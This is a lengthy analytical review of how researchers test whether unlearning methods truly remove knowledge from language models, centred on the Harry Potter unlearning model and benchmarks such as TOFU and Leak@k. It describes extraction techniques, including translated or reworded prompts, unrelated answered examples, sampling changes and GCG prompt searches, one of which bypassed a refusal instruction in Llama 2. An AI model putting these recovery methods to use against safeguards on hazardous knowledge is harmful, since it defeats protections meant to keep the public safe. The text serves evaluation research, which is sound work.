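A model that has lost a fact should fail to produce it however the tester asks. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, checked this for two methods other than the Harry Potter one. LLMU reverses the training goal on the target text and adds a second term that keeps the model close to the original on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes the target text. Doshi and Stickland used each method to remove either general biology knowledge or hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then asked multiple-choice questions in altered forms.

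Some alterations changed the question itself by translating it into eleven languages, rewriting it as a poem or a conversation, replacing technical terms with simpler words, or putting filler text in front. Others left the question unchanged and placed five answered questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or chemistry, before it. These examples don't contain the answer, but they show the model what an answer looks like.

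Accuracy rose more than tenfold in some cases, but three results for Llama 3 show that this is less impressive than it sounds. The columns headed "when answering" count only the questions the model answered, correctly or not.

| Method and subject | Original model | Plain question | Best altered question | Plain, when answering | Altered, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, computer security | 0.466 | 0.010 | 0.178 (in Farsi) | 0.514 | 0.468 |
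| LLMU, general biology | 0.696 | 0.117 | 0.396 (after chemistry examples) | 0.572 | 0.643 |
| RMU, hazardous biology | 0.710 | 0.108 | 0.213 (after arithmetic examples) | 0.296 | 0.304 |

In the first row, translating the questions into Farsi raised accuracy from 1 percent to about 18 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. The scores imply that the model answered about 2 percent of the plain questions and 38 percent of the translated ones, and was right about half the time in both cases. So the translation made it answer more often, but not more accurately. Its accuracy when it did answer suggests that the knowledge survived, though the few plain questions it answered may have been unusually easy.

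The second row is better evidence that knowledge survived. After the chemistry examples, the model answered about 62 percent of the biology questions and got 64 percent of those right, not far below the original model's 70 percent. In the third row, only about 30 percent of the answers were right, which is close to guessing. Doshi and Stickland report a statistical test that ruled out random answers, but this row shows far less surviving knowledge than the other two.

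Failure to answer is also a problem for completion prompts, because a refusal or nonsense scores 0 for familiarity. Reporting both how often the model gave a sensible answer and how often those answers were right would distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has only stopped answering.

Singh and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. They had other models write 15 paraphrases of each question about five little-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars. They also asked each version again after showing the model three questions and answers about facts it was supposed to keep. These extra versions raised measured knowledge in the unlearned models by up to 43 percent compared with asking once. They also tested rejection tuning, which trains a model to say it doesn't know, on a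 benchmark about famous people. Under the strict rule, the model could still fill in 89.1 percent of the blanks, compared with 91.0 percent before unlearning.

More attempts also produce more lucky guesses. A model that answered a yes-or-no question at random 15 times would almost certainly be right at least once. Singh and colleagues therefore used questions whose answers are specific dates, names or places. Even so, the strict rule raised the original model's score by 31 percent, so a fair comparison scores both models under the same rule.

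The form of the prompts favoured the Harry Potter model, because it was fine-tuned on passages from the novels and most of the prompts are sentences written to imitate them. *DUET* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, suggests how much such a match can help. When the researchers turned Harry Potter questions into passages to complete, the version of their model that they had trained on statements, with completion in mind, did best. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which unlearned models made many errors on the questions used in their unlearning but far fewer on other questions about the same claims. Correct answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, the type most like completion prompts, were harder to suppress than correct answers to true-or-false questions, so a tester who used only true-or-false questions would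 have overestimated the forgetting.

### Separating recitation from knowledge

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested separately whether a model could still recite a text and whether it retained the information in it. The organisers fine-tuned two language models to memorise invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams then submitted code to make the models forget half of the documents and keep the rest. The organisers ran the code themselves on documents they had kept private. If they had released these documents, a team could have retrained a model on only the ones it was supposed to keep.

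To test recitation, the organisers chose a random point in the second half of each document, gave the model the preceding sentences and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. ROUGE-L suits this test better than it suits factual questions because the wording matters here. To test knowledge, they asked questions with one short answer. For the stories and the real biographies, they discarded any question that one of three other models could not answer when given the document. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, ignoring capitalisation, so a model that gave the right date in a full sentence would have appeared to have forgotten it.

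The two tests sometimes gave different results. On the real biographies that the larger model should have forgotten, the team Mr. Snuffleupagus scored 0.916 out of 1 for stopping recitation but only 0.566 for removing knowledge. The model no longer reproduced the biographies, but it still answered 43 percent of the questions about them.

Passing both the recitation and knowledge tests did not guarantee that a model had forgotten the documents. The team ZJUKLAB scored at least 0.98 for recitation and a perfect 1 for knowledge on all three types of document. The organisers also ran a membership test, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. They compared forgotten biographies with similar ones that the model had never seen. ZJUKLAB scored 0.048 out of 1, which means that the two groups were almost perfectly distinguishable. Ramakrishna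 and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was still partly in the model. Unlearning may instead have made the forgotten biographies less probable than the unseen ones. That would also reveal that the model had been trained on them, since otherwise it would assign similar probabilities to both groups.

The 300 Harry Potter prompts test recitation and knowledge together, and only a few kinds of answer would show which ability the model still had. A tester could add real passages to test recitation and short factual questions to test knowledge, and report the results separately.

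### Damage to knowledge the model should keep

Models that scored high for forgetting often got worse in other ways. ZJUKLAB's model answered only 53 percent of the questions about the stories it was supposed to remember. The winning team's model, from AILS-NTUA, lost less of that knowledge, but its accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and it reportedly produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

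Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used purpose-written prompts to search for such damage. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the material to be forgotten. For their first set of prompts, they took keywords from that material and built harmless questions around them. If the material describes how to mix a bomb, a prompt might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

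They tested four unlearning methods, including LLMU and RMU, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, none of the answers in this first set got the lowest grade, which usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible reply. Afterwards, between 31.7 and 75.2 percent did, depending on the method. After RMU, 45.7 percent did, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 0.585 to 0.574. The RMU model could not give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to other sciences.

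For a second set, Ko and colleagues trained a language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and rewarded it most for valid questions that produced gibberish. With RMU, the unlearned model got the lowest grade on 98.7 percent of the questions they kept. Because the researchers selected these questions for failure, the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions. It does show that such failures exist and that a search can find them. The keyword questions give a better idea of how common the failures are near the forgotten topic, because they were written without reference to any particular model.

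The Harry Potter method could have the same problem, because its training suppresses words and names that also occur outside the novels, such as "wands" and "Ron". Prompts about stage magicians, other boarding-school stories, British folklore or real people called Harry would be suitable tests. Lynch and colleagues did find losses in neighbouring subjects, including English mythology.

Repairing the damage by further fine-tuning, as Eldan and Russinovich proposed, can undo the forgetting. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model, using the questions it had failed. When they trained it to imitate the original model's answers, none of its answers to the keyword questions got the lowest grade any more, but the share of harmful replies to the prompts it was meant to have unlearned rose from zero to 90 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions raised that share to 10 percent, and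 a new search still found more failures. If someone repaired the Harry Potter model with encyclopedia articles about the series, its score of 0.007 would no longer apply, and they would have to run the 300 prompts again.

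## Reading next-token probabilities

A completion test records only the words the model writes, so it can easily miss a telltale name that had a 2 percent chance of coming next. Someone with the model's weights can read that probability directly. Eldan and Russinovich did this for 30 prompts and calculated their second familiarity score from the probabilities.

### The 30-prompt probe

They picked 30 of their completion prompts that they could adapt so that the next token alone would show familiarity with the books. One is "Harry Potter studies", where "magic" shows familiarity and "law" does not. They ran each prompt through the model once, without letting it write anything, and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Then they sorted the tokens by hand into content-specific ones, which show knowledge of the series, and generic ones. The score is the total probability of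 the content-specific tokens, averaged over the prompts:

familiarity = (1/30) × Σᵢ Σ_{t ∈ Cᵢ} p(t | prompt i)

Cᵢ is the set of content-specific tokens for prompt i. The score fell from 0.244 for the original model to 0.062 after 20 steps of fine-tuning, 0.022 after 40, 0.012 after 60 and 0.006 after 120.

The probability score has a finer scale than the graded completions. Over the last 40 steps, it fell from 0.011 to 0.006 while the graded score stayed the same, so the extra training still made telltale tokens less likely. The two scores end at similar values, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the 30 prompts come from the same set of 300.

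Eldan and Russinovich print the probabilities for five prompts. The table gives some of the tokens, with each prompt cut to its last words.

| Prompt ends with | Next token | Original model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry Potter studies" | magic | 0.2241 | 0.1777 | 0.0000 |
| | the | 0.0859 | 0.2027 | 0.5735 |
| "finally tell Professor" | D | 0.7185 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
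| | McG | 0.2815 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| "he felt the scar on his" | fore | 1.0000 | 0.3590 | 0.1897 |
| | hand | 0.0000 | 0.3154 | 0.6210 |
| "every wizard knew as the" | Gr | 0.7554 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | G | 0.0217 | 0.1627 | 0.0958 |
| "because they were" (of newspaper pictures) | moving | 0.4611 | 0.0208 | 0.0157 |
| | in | 0.2307 | 0.5505 | 0.7045 |

The score depends on which tokens are counted. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model gives "magic" and "Magic" a combined probability of 0.266. It also gives 0.080 to "Div", 0.061 to "W" and 0.049 to "Def", which presumably begin "Divination", "Witchcraft" or "Wizardry", and "Defense Against the Dark Arts". Counting these too raises the total to 0.457. Two careful people could therefore report very different scores for the same prompt, and the paper doesn't list which tokens it counted. Having two people sort the tokens independently,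 without knowing which model gives each token a higher probability, would show how much their choices change the score.

Some tokens fit neither group. The original model gives "at" a probability of 0.167, and Eldan and Russinovich mention "at the Hogwarts school" as a likely continuation. A model with no knowledge of Harry Potter might also write "at", followed by the name of a local school. The same goes for "the", which could lead to "the Dark Arts" or "the sciences". After 120 steps "the" has more than half of the probability, and the probe doesn't show what would have followed it. A tester could find out by adding "the" to the prompt and reading the next set of probabilities.

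The prompts also show that the model lost different kinds of knowledge at different speeds. The probabilities of "Div" and "Def" had dropped to 0.0000 after 20 steps. After 60 steps, the graded completion score had fallen by 94 percent, but "magic" and "Magic" still had a combined probability of 0.239, 90 percent of the original figure. A tester who looked only at the completions would have thought the unlearning was nearly complete, even though on this prompt the model still linked "Harry Potter" with "magic" almost as strongly as before.

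Because the model works with fragments, it is often unclear which word a token belongs to. In the prompt about telling Professor somebody something, "D" and "McG" plainly stand for Dumbledore and McGonagall. After 20 steps their probabilities had fallen to 0.126 and 0.187, and the probability of "S" had risen from 0.0000 to 0.254. The "S" may be the start of "Snape", in which case some of the probability had moved from two of the books' teachers to a third, or it may be the start of an ordinary surname. The "G" after the prompt about the goblins' bank could begin a misspelt "Gringotts" or a sensible guess such as "Goblin Bank".

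### What the average hides

After 120 steps, the model still assigned a probability of 0.1897 to "fore", the start of "forehead", in the sentence about the scar. Averaged over 30 prompts, this token alone would add 0.0063 to the score. If Eldan and Russinovich counted it as content-specific, it accounts for the entire reported average of 0.006, and the other 29 prompts together contributed almost nothing.

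A score of 0.006 could also arise if every prompt gave telltale tokens a probability of 0.006. Someone who sampled one of those prompts ten times would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing a telltale token, compared with about an 88 percent chance of seeing "fore" if all the probability were on the scar prompt and they sampled that. A user who wants to extract something will choose the prompt most likely to reveal it, so the highest probability on any prompt matters at least as much as the average. It matters even more under a standard like the European Data Protection Board's, which protects each person in the data separately.

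The remaining 0.19 may not reflect knowledge. People get scars on their foreheads, so even a model that had never trained on the novels would give "fore" some probability. If that probability were about 0.19, the unlearned model would have forgotten the fact completely, and the whole final score would be an artefact of the sorting. If it were 0.02, most of the 0.19 would reflect knowledge of the novels. Only a comparison with a model never trained on them could settle this, though running the 30 prompts on the unmodified Phi-1.5 would have given a rough idea.

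Readers can also learn little from the average about prompts on which the original model showed no familiarity. An average of 0.244 over 30 prompts is a total of 7.32. If the obvious tokens counted, the prompts about studies, the professor, the scar and the bank contribute at least 3.02, and the other 26 average no more than about 0.17. The printed examples are therefore not typical, and the original model probably had little familiarity to remove on many of the 30 prompts.

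The printed tables don't quite match the reported averages. After 60 steps, the probabilities of "fore", "magic" and "Magic" add up to 0.598, which alone would give an average of 0.020, but the reported average is 0.012. Either some of these tokens were not counted as content-specific, or the tables and the averages come from different runs.

In the original model's column after "finally tell Professor", the probabilities of "D" and "McG" also sum to exactly 1.0000, which leaves nothing for the rest of a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero. The rest could be small enough to round to zero, but the other tables also suggest a cut-off. Their probabilities drop abruptly from 0.0306 or 0.0166 to 0.0000, and hardly any printed value lies between zero and 0.01. The software seems to have kept only the most probable tokens and perhaps rescaled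 their probabilities to sum to one, though the paper does not describe such a step. If so, "0.0000" means "below the cut-off", and the average of 0.006 could leave out telltale tokens that are individually improbable.

The sorting also had a cut-off, covering only tokens whose probability was non-negligible in at least one of the models. After 120 steps, the tokens listed for "Harry Potter studies" account for 74 percent of the probability. Most of the other 26 percent is presumably harmless, but that 26 percent is over forty times the reported average.

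### Scoring a whole answer

Many of these ambiguities disappear if the tester scores a complete answer instead of its first token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

For example, if "D" has a probability of 0.02 and the remaining pieces of "Dumbledore" together have a probability of 0.95 once "D" is in place, the full name has a probability of 0.019. If the model would continue "D" as "Davies" instead, the probability of "Dumbledore" is close to zero. *Leak@k* reports that in unlearned models the first token of a forgotten answer is unlikely, but once it is sampled, the model produces the rest with high confidence. This supports probing the first telltale token, since unlearning seems to have most of its effect there, but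 the later tokens are needed to identify which answer that token begins.

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Testers therefore usually take the n-th root of the probability of an n-token answer, which gives a typical probability per token. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.36 and a four-token answer with a probability of 0.13 both come to about 0.6 per token.

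A low probability for the right answer could mean that the model has lost the fact, but also that it has become worse at writing sentences of any kind. TOFU's truth ratio deals with this by comparing the right answer with wrong ones in the same form:

R = [average over false answers of P(false answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(true answer | question)^(1/length)

The formula uses a paraphrase of the true answer from the training data, because a model may assign the exact training sentence a higher probability for its wording alone.

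Suppose the question is what Harry's owl is called. The original model gives "His owl has the name Hedwig" a per-token probability of 0.6, and gives the same sentence with three other names 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The false answers average 0.15, so R is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, and the true answer is clearly more probable. If unlearning lowers the true answer to 0.30 while the false ones average 0.27, R rises to 0.9, and the true answer is barely more probable than the false ones. If unlearning instead damages the model so that all four probabilities halve, R stays at 0.25, so general damage isn't counted as forgetting.

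A model that never saw the fact may still have a ratio well above or below 1 on a given question, because some false answers sound more plausible than others. TOFU therefore compares the ratios with the reference model's instead of with 1. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can also detect unlearning that has gone too far and made the true name much less likely than the false ones.

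The ratio covers only the answers that the tester wrote down, so it could reveal a model's knowledge even if the model assigns tiny probabilities to all of them and refuses to answer in practice. This is an advantage in a test of forgetting. But if the false answers are badly chosen, such as names nobody would give an owl, R will also be low for a model that doesn't know the answer. The Harry Potter model has no reference, but a tester could still see how far its ratios had moved from the original model's.

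### Min-K% Prob and the audit of the Harry Potter model

Membership tests like the one in the SemEval competition, which researchers call membership inference, also rely on probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% Prob. The idea is that most words in a passage are predictable whether or not a model has seen it, so they carry little information. An unseen passage will usually contain a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a passage from the training data will contain fewer of them. The method keeps only the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

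Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ_{xᵢ ∈ Min-K%(x)} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

E is the number of tokens kept. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on separate validation data and chose 20. In a sentence of ten tokens, k = 20 keeps the two least probable. If these have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is about −3.5. If they have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the score is about −6.2, and the sentence is less likely to come from the training data.

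The test of Min-K% Prob used 394 Wikipedia articles about events old enough to be in the training data of several models, and 394 about events after the start of 2023, which could not be. When one article of each kind was compared, Min-K% Prob was higher for the one about the older event 72 percent of the time on average. The figure for perplexity, which is based on the average over all tokens, was 67 percent, and guessing would give 50. The method is weak evidence about any single text, because a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unseen articles correctly flagged only 22 percent of the seen ones.

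Shi and colleagues then used this score to audit the published Harry Potter model. They cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and scored each one with both the original and the unlearned model. They flagged a passage as a possible failure of unlearning if its two scores were within a factor of 1.15 of each other. This flagged 188 passages, while perplexity flagged none. For each of the 188, they gave the unlearned model the first 200 words and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated how closely the continuations resembled the real text on a scale from 1 to 5, and a second model, SimCSE, scored their similarity in meaning from 0 to 1.

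For ten passages the GPT-4 rating was 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues also report that 5.3 percent of the completions reached this level. Ten out of 188 is 5.3 percent, so this is probably the same result stated twice. (If it referred to all 3,760 sampled continuations, it would mean about 200 of them.)

The printed examples are weaker evidence that the model remembers the books than their ratings suggest. In the prompt for the one rated 5, Harry has eaten a plant, is standing in a lake, has grown gills and is about to do the only thing that makes sense. The model wrote that he let the water rush in, that his legs turned into flippers and that his hands became webbed. The novel does mention webbed hands and feet like flippers, but a writer who had never read it might well invent the same details. In another example, the prompt mentions a troll, a foul smell and gigantic feet, and the model described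 a troll. It also invented a "Mr. Hufflepuff", which would be surprising from a model that remembered the books. GPT-4 was instructed to judge content and context, which the shared opening partly fixes, and to avoid a rating of 3 where possible, which encouraged it to rate a middling resemblance 2 or 4.

The selection of passages is also ambiguous. A passage's score hardly changes if the model still remembers the passage or if it never particularly remembered it, so the 188 passages may include some that the original model never remembered. Shi and colleagues report no ratings for continuations by the original model or by a model not trained on the novels, either of which would have helped show what a rating of 4 means.

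Their second experiment produced better evidence. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, applied the same filter and kept 103. The unlearned model answered each question 20 times. On average, its answers contained 23 percent of the words in GPT-4's reference answers, compared with 10 percent for the questions the filter rejected. Shi and colleagues print eight correct answers, which they checked against the books. Some are easy to guess. Two of them say that a dragon guards a treasure or a bank vault, which is the obvious reply in a fantasy story. "Avis", the spell that conjures birds, is Latin for "bird". But the model also named Hagrid's giant spider as Aragog and answered that "Alohomora" unlocks doors. Neither answer was in the question, and a model with no knowledge of the series would be very unlikely to produce them.

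The unlearned model retained more than the "Hogwarts" and "Mudblood" that Eldan and Russinovich had published as examples. The new leaks resemble the old ones. The model attributed "Alohomora" to a "Magic for Good" series by a John G. Hartness, much as it had placed Hogwarts in a "Harry Hex" series. The new leaks are also consistent with the defence that only encyclopedia-level knowledge survived, since the model could easily have learned the leaked information from an encyclopedia or a fan site.

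Later work has cast doubt on membership inference itself. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, review research that attributes the reported successes, including those of Shi and colleagues, to differences between the two sets of texts. Articles written before 2017 differ from articles written after 2022 in vocabulary and formatting, so a method can tell them apart without detecting whether the model trained on them. When researchers removed these differences, most methods did no better than guessing.

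This objection only partly affects the audit. The audit compared two models on the same passage, so the age of the text was the same for both, and the correct answers about Aragog and Alohomora still count regardless of why Shi and colleagues asked the questions. But the objection does mean that an auditor cannot score a passage from the novels with the unlearned model alone and conclude from a high or low value whether the model still remembers it. That would require comparable passages that the model had certainly never seen, and there are no unpublished Harry Potter novels to take them from.

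Rossi and colleagues found a way to obtain comparable unseen text for some other kinds of data. Code repositories and technical forums contain long random strings, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses, whose format is public. An auditor can generate any number of fresh strings in the same format. A model that never trained on the real string would rank it above 99 fresh ones only by chance, one time in a hundred. This method would suit a test of whether a model had forgotten a code repository, but not a novel, which has no such strings.

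### How often a rare answer appears

A tester who knows the probability of an answer can work out how often users will see it. As with leaks across the 300 completion prompts, if the answer has probability p, the chance of at least one appearance in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, but greedy decoding normally won't produce it.

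Whether a telltale token appears in a model's samples depends on the sampling settings. The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities, and values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 90 percent and the telltale token has 1 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between them grows from 90 to 8,100, so the telltale token falls to roughly 0.01 percent and will probably not appear in 100 samples. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software samples only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent, so a token outside this group can't appear. A developer can therefore make a model look more forgetful by changing these two settings, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can change them back.

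Scholten and colleagues, who found that the Harry Potter model leaked under sampling but apparently not under greedy decoding, worked out how to turn such samples into a guarantee. They draw n answers to a question, count the number S that leak, and compute an upper limit on the true leak rate:

M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

B is a quantile of the beta distribution, which standard statistical software provides, and α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. The default settings are 1,024 samples and α = 0.01. With no leaks in 1,024 samples, the limit is 0.45 percent, so a tester could say with 99 percent confidence that the next answer has less than a 1 in 200 chance of leaking.

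The same formula helps interpret Scholten and colleagues' main result for the Harry Potter model, where the upper limit exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. An upper limit can be far above the true rate when there are few samples, but not when there are 1,024. With that many, the limit exceeds 10 percent only if roughly 80 or more answers leak. If they used their default of 1,024 samples here, the model gave an answer containing the right keyword at least about 8 percent of the time on each of these questions. They also sampled with top-p at 0.9, which hides the rarest answers, so unrestricted sampling might have revealed more leaks.

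However, they counted keywords, and they don't report how often a model that had never trained on the novels would have used the same words. Such a model could use them quite often when answering a question like the one about what guards the vaults at Gringotts. Their guarantee also covers only the exact question asked and not, as they acknowledge, a rephrased version.

A more general limit covers scores that are not simply yes or no, such as the share of the right answer's words that a reply contains. It is the observed share of answers above a chosen score plus a margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n), which is 0.047 for 1,024 samples. Even a model that never leaked would therefore get a limit of 4.7 percent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 23,000 samples per question. Where a tester can define a leak as present or absent, the binary version needs far fewer samples.

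Scholten and colleagues also propose a remedy, which builds on NPO, a method that trains a model to treat the target answers as ones to avoid. They add a training term that makes the model more certain of its output on the target questions, so that sampling rarely departs from the greedy answer. This reduced leaks in their experiments on TOFU. But the training acts directly on the quantity that the test measures, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may still have the right one in its weights. *Leak@k* objects that the remedy reduces the variety of the output without removing the knowledge. Its own experiments found no benefit, as NPO leaked slightly more with the extra term than without it.

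### Measuring the worst of many answers

The measure that gives *Leak@k* its name is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how much one answer gives away. To estimate leak@k, the researchers draw 200 answers per question and average the highest score over every possible choice of k of them. Drawing only k answers and taking the highest score would give results that vary a lot between attempts. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers leak and k is 100. The chance that a random selection of 100 misses both is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or 0.249, so leak@100 is 0.751.

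*Leak@k* applied this to a Llama model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on TOFU, that was supposed to forget 20 invented authors. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows some of the results for unrestricted sampling. GradDiff reverses the training goal on the material to be forgotten and trains normally on everything else, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is a method that *Leak@k* introduces.

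| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| NPO with the extra term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

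*Leak@k* presents the rise from left to right as evidence that most unlearning methods produce only an illusion of forgetting, but the retrained model's score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, even though it was never trained on the authors in question. With 128 attempts, it produces an answer judged correct for more than three in five questions, through luck, educated guesses or mistakes by the model that judges the answers. For example, one question from another benchmark in the same study is which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the relevant article produced the right answer, 669, within 64 samples.

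The evidence of surviving knowledge is therefore how far an unlearned model scores above the retrained one. For NPO, this gap is 0.037 with one sample and 0.123 with 128. For the original model, it is 0.119 and 0.264. By this measure, NPO removed about 70 percent of the detectable knowledge if users ask once, but only a little over half if they ask 128 times. Repeated sampling does reveal knowledge that a single answer does not show, but the effect is much smaller than the raw figure of 0.745 suggests.

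The comparison also shows how many samples are worth drawing. A good measure should give very different scores to a model that knows the answers and one that does not. The gap between the original and the retrained model grows from 0.119 with one sample to 0.283 with 32, then shrinks to 0.264 with 128, because extra samples give the retrained model more chances to guess correctly. In this experiment, drawing more than about 32 samples raised the scores without separating the models better. The best number will differ for other questions, since a lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a rare name than when it is a profession or a country.

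BLUR-NPO and RULE score below the retrained model. This might be good enough for a company that wants to stop its model from naming a person, and RULE did not sacrifice the model's other knowledge, which scored slightly higher than the retrained model's. But a score far below that of a model that never learned the answer suggests that the model is avoiding the right answer, like one that picks the wrong name almost every time. This is especially likely with RULE, because each round of its training samples answers to the target questions, finds the ones that leak and trains the model against them. Its low score therefore mostly shows that the training worked on those same questions.

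The sampling settings also affect how much leaks. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, the leak scores on TOFU hardly increased with the number of samples, and raising the temperature alone made little difference. Raising top-p to 1.0 exposed the leaks even at a low temperature. For one question about an author born in Tel Aviv, NPO's most revealing answer out of 128 at the lower top-p was "Amos Golan", the same wrong name that the retrained model gave. At the higher top-p, it was the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, while the retrained model still answered "Amos Golan".

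## Why checking for forgetting resembles jailbreaking

The claim that a model has forgotten the Harry Potter novels covers every possible input, but completion prompts and token probabilities test only the inputs the tester thought of. Researchers who study chatbot safety face the same difficulty. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and other people look for inputs that make it comply anyway, which is called jailbreaking. Eldan and Russinovich write that "unlearning verification parallels endeavors like jailbreaking in adversarial nature". They also acknowledge that an evaluation based on prompts and completions "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information".

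### One leak against many clean answers

In its plainest form, the claim says that no input makes the model reveal the knowledge. If L(x) is the probability that the reply to an input x contains a leak, the claim is about the worst case:

max L(x) ≈ 0, over all inputs x

A test with n prompts estimates an average:

(1/n) × Σᵢ L(xᵢ)

A single input that reliably produces a leak refutes the claim that a model has forgotten. A high average leakage across inputs also refutes it, because the maximum can't be lower than the average. A low average leaves the claim open, because each clean answer rules out only one input, and inputs that nobody tried may still produce leaks. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different prompts of only ten tokens. Most of them are nonsense, but nonsense can also make a model leak.

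The average also depends on which prompts the tester includes. Adding 300 prompts about cooking to Eldan and Russinovich's test would have halved the final familiarity score, and adding ten rewordings of a prompt that elicits a leak would have raised it, without any change to the model. An average is still useful for comparing training steps on fixed prompts, or for estimating how often ordinary users will see a leak if the prompts resemble what those users type.

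In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adopt the worst-case standard for hazardous knowledge. They consider unlearning a failure if at least one method recovers significant accuracy without teaching the model the answers.

No search can cover every input, so a tester can never confirm that no input elicits the knowledge. But a failed search is stronger evidence of forgetting if the same search succeeds on a model that certainly has the knowledge, such as the original model instructed to feign ignorance.

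### Prompt searches from jailbreak research

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, and Lynch and colleagues later tried prompts in that style on the Harry Potter model. Researchers have also automated the work with algorithms such as the widely used greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It starts with a string of random tokens and a target text for the model to produce. At each step, it computes how small changes to each token would affect the probability of the target, shortlists promising replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. After hundreds of steps, the resulting string often looks like gibberish. The target in a jailbreak is usually the start of a compliant reply, but someone testing for memory can use a passage that the model is supposed to have forgotten.

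Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this search into a measure, the adversarial compression ratio:

ACR = (tokens in the target text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it)

The model has to reproduce the text exactly under greedy decoding. Schwarzschild and colleagues divide the length of the text by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it, and count the text as memorised if this ratio is above 1. For a 24-token quotation, a shortest prompt of 6 tokens gives a ratio of 4, and one of 30 tokens gives 0.8. The prompt has to be shorter than the text because anyone can make a model produce a text by including it in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

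The search for a short prompt starts by running GCG with five tokens for up to 200 steps. If a run succeeds, the next one uses one token fewer, and if it fails, the next one uses five more tokens and allows more steps. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio could be higher than the one found.

In tests on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, the search found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from news articles that appeared after the models' training. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, it found a shorter prompt for 47 percent of famous quotations, but for 11 percent once ChatGPT had paraphrased them. The ratio therefore mostly detects memory of exact wording, and a model could know the whole plot of a novel even if none of the book's sentences were compressible.

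They also ran the search on a model that certainly had the knowledge. They instructed the chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotations, and it refused to give one. With the instruction in place, the search still found a short string that elicited the same quotation as before. Over five quotations, the average ratio was above 4 both with and without the instruction. (The count covers only the tokens that the search chose, and leaves out the fixed request for a quotation.)

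### What these searches found in the Harry Potter model

Schwarzschild and colleagues report three signs that the Harry Potter model had not forgotten. The simplest, which needed no search, came from asking in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape were. The model correctly placed all three in J.K. Rowling's novels and added that Snape teaches at a school of magic. In English, it had called Harry Potter a British actor. Two of the Russian questions mentioned the Harry Potter book, but none named Rowling or gave Snape's job, so the model must have supplied both. Presumably the fine-tuning, which used English passages, changed the model's English answers much more than its Russian ones. An encyclopedia contains all of this information, as it does for the earlier leaks.

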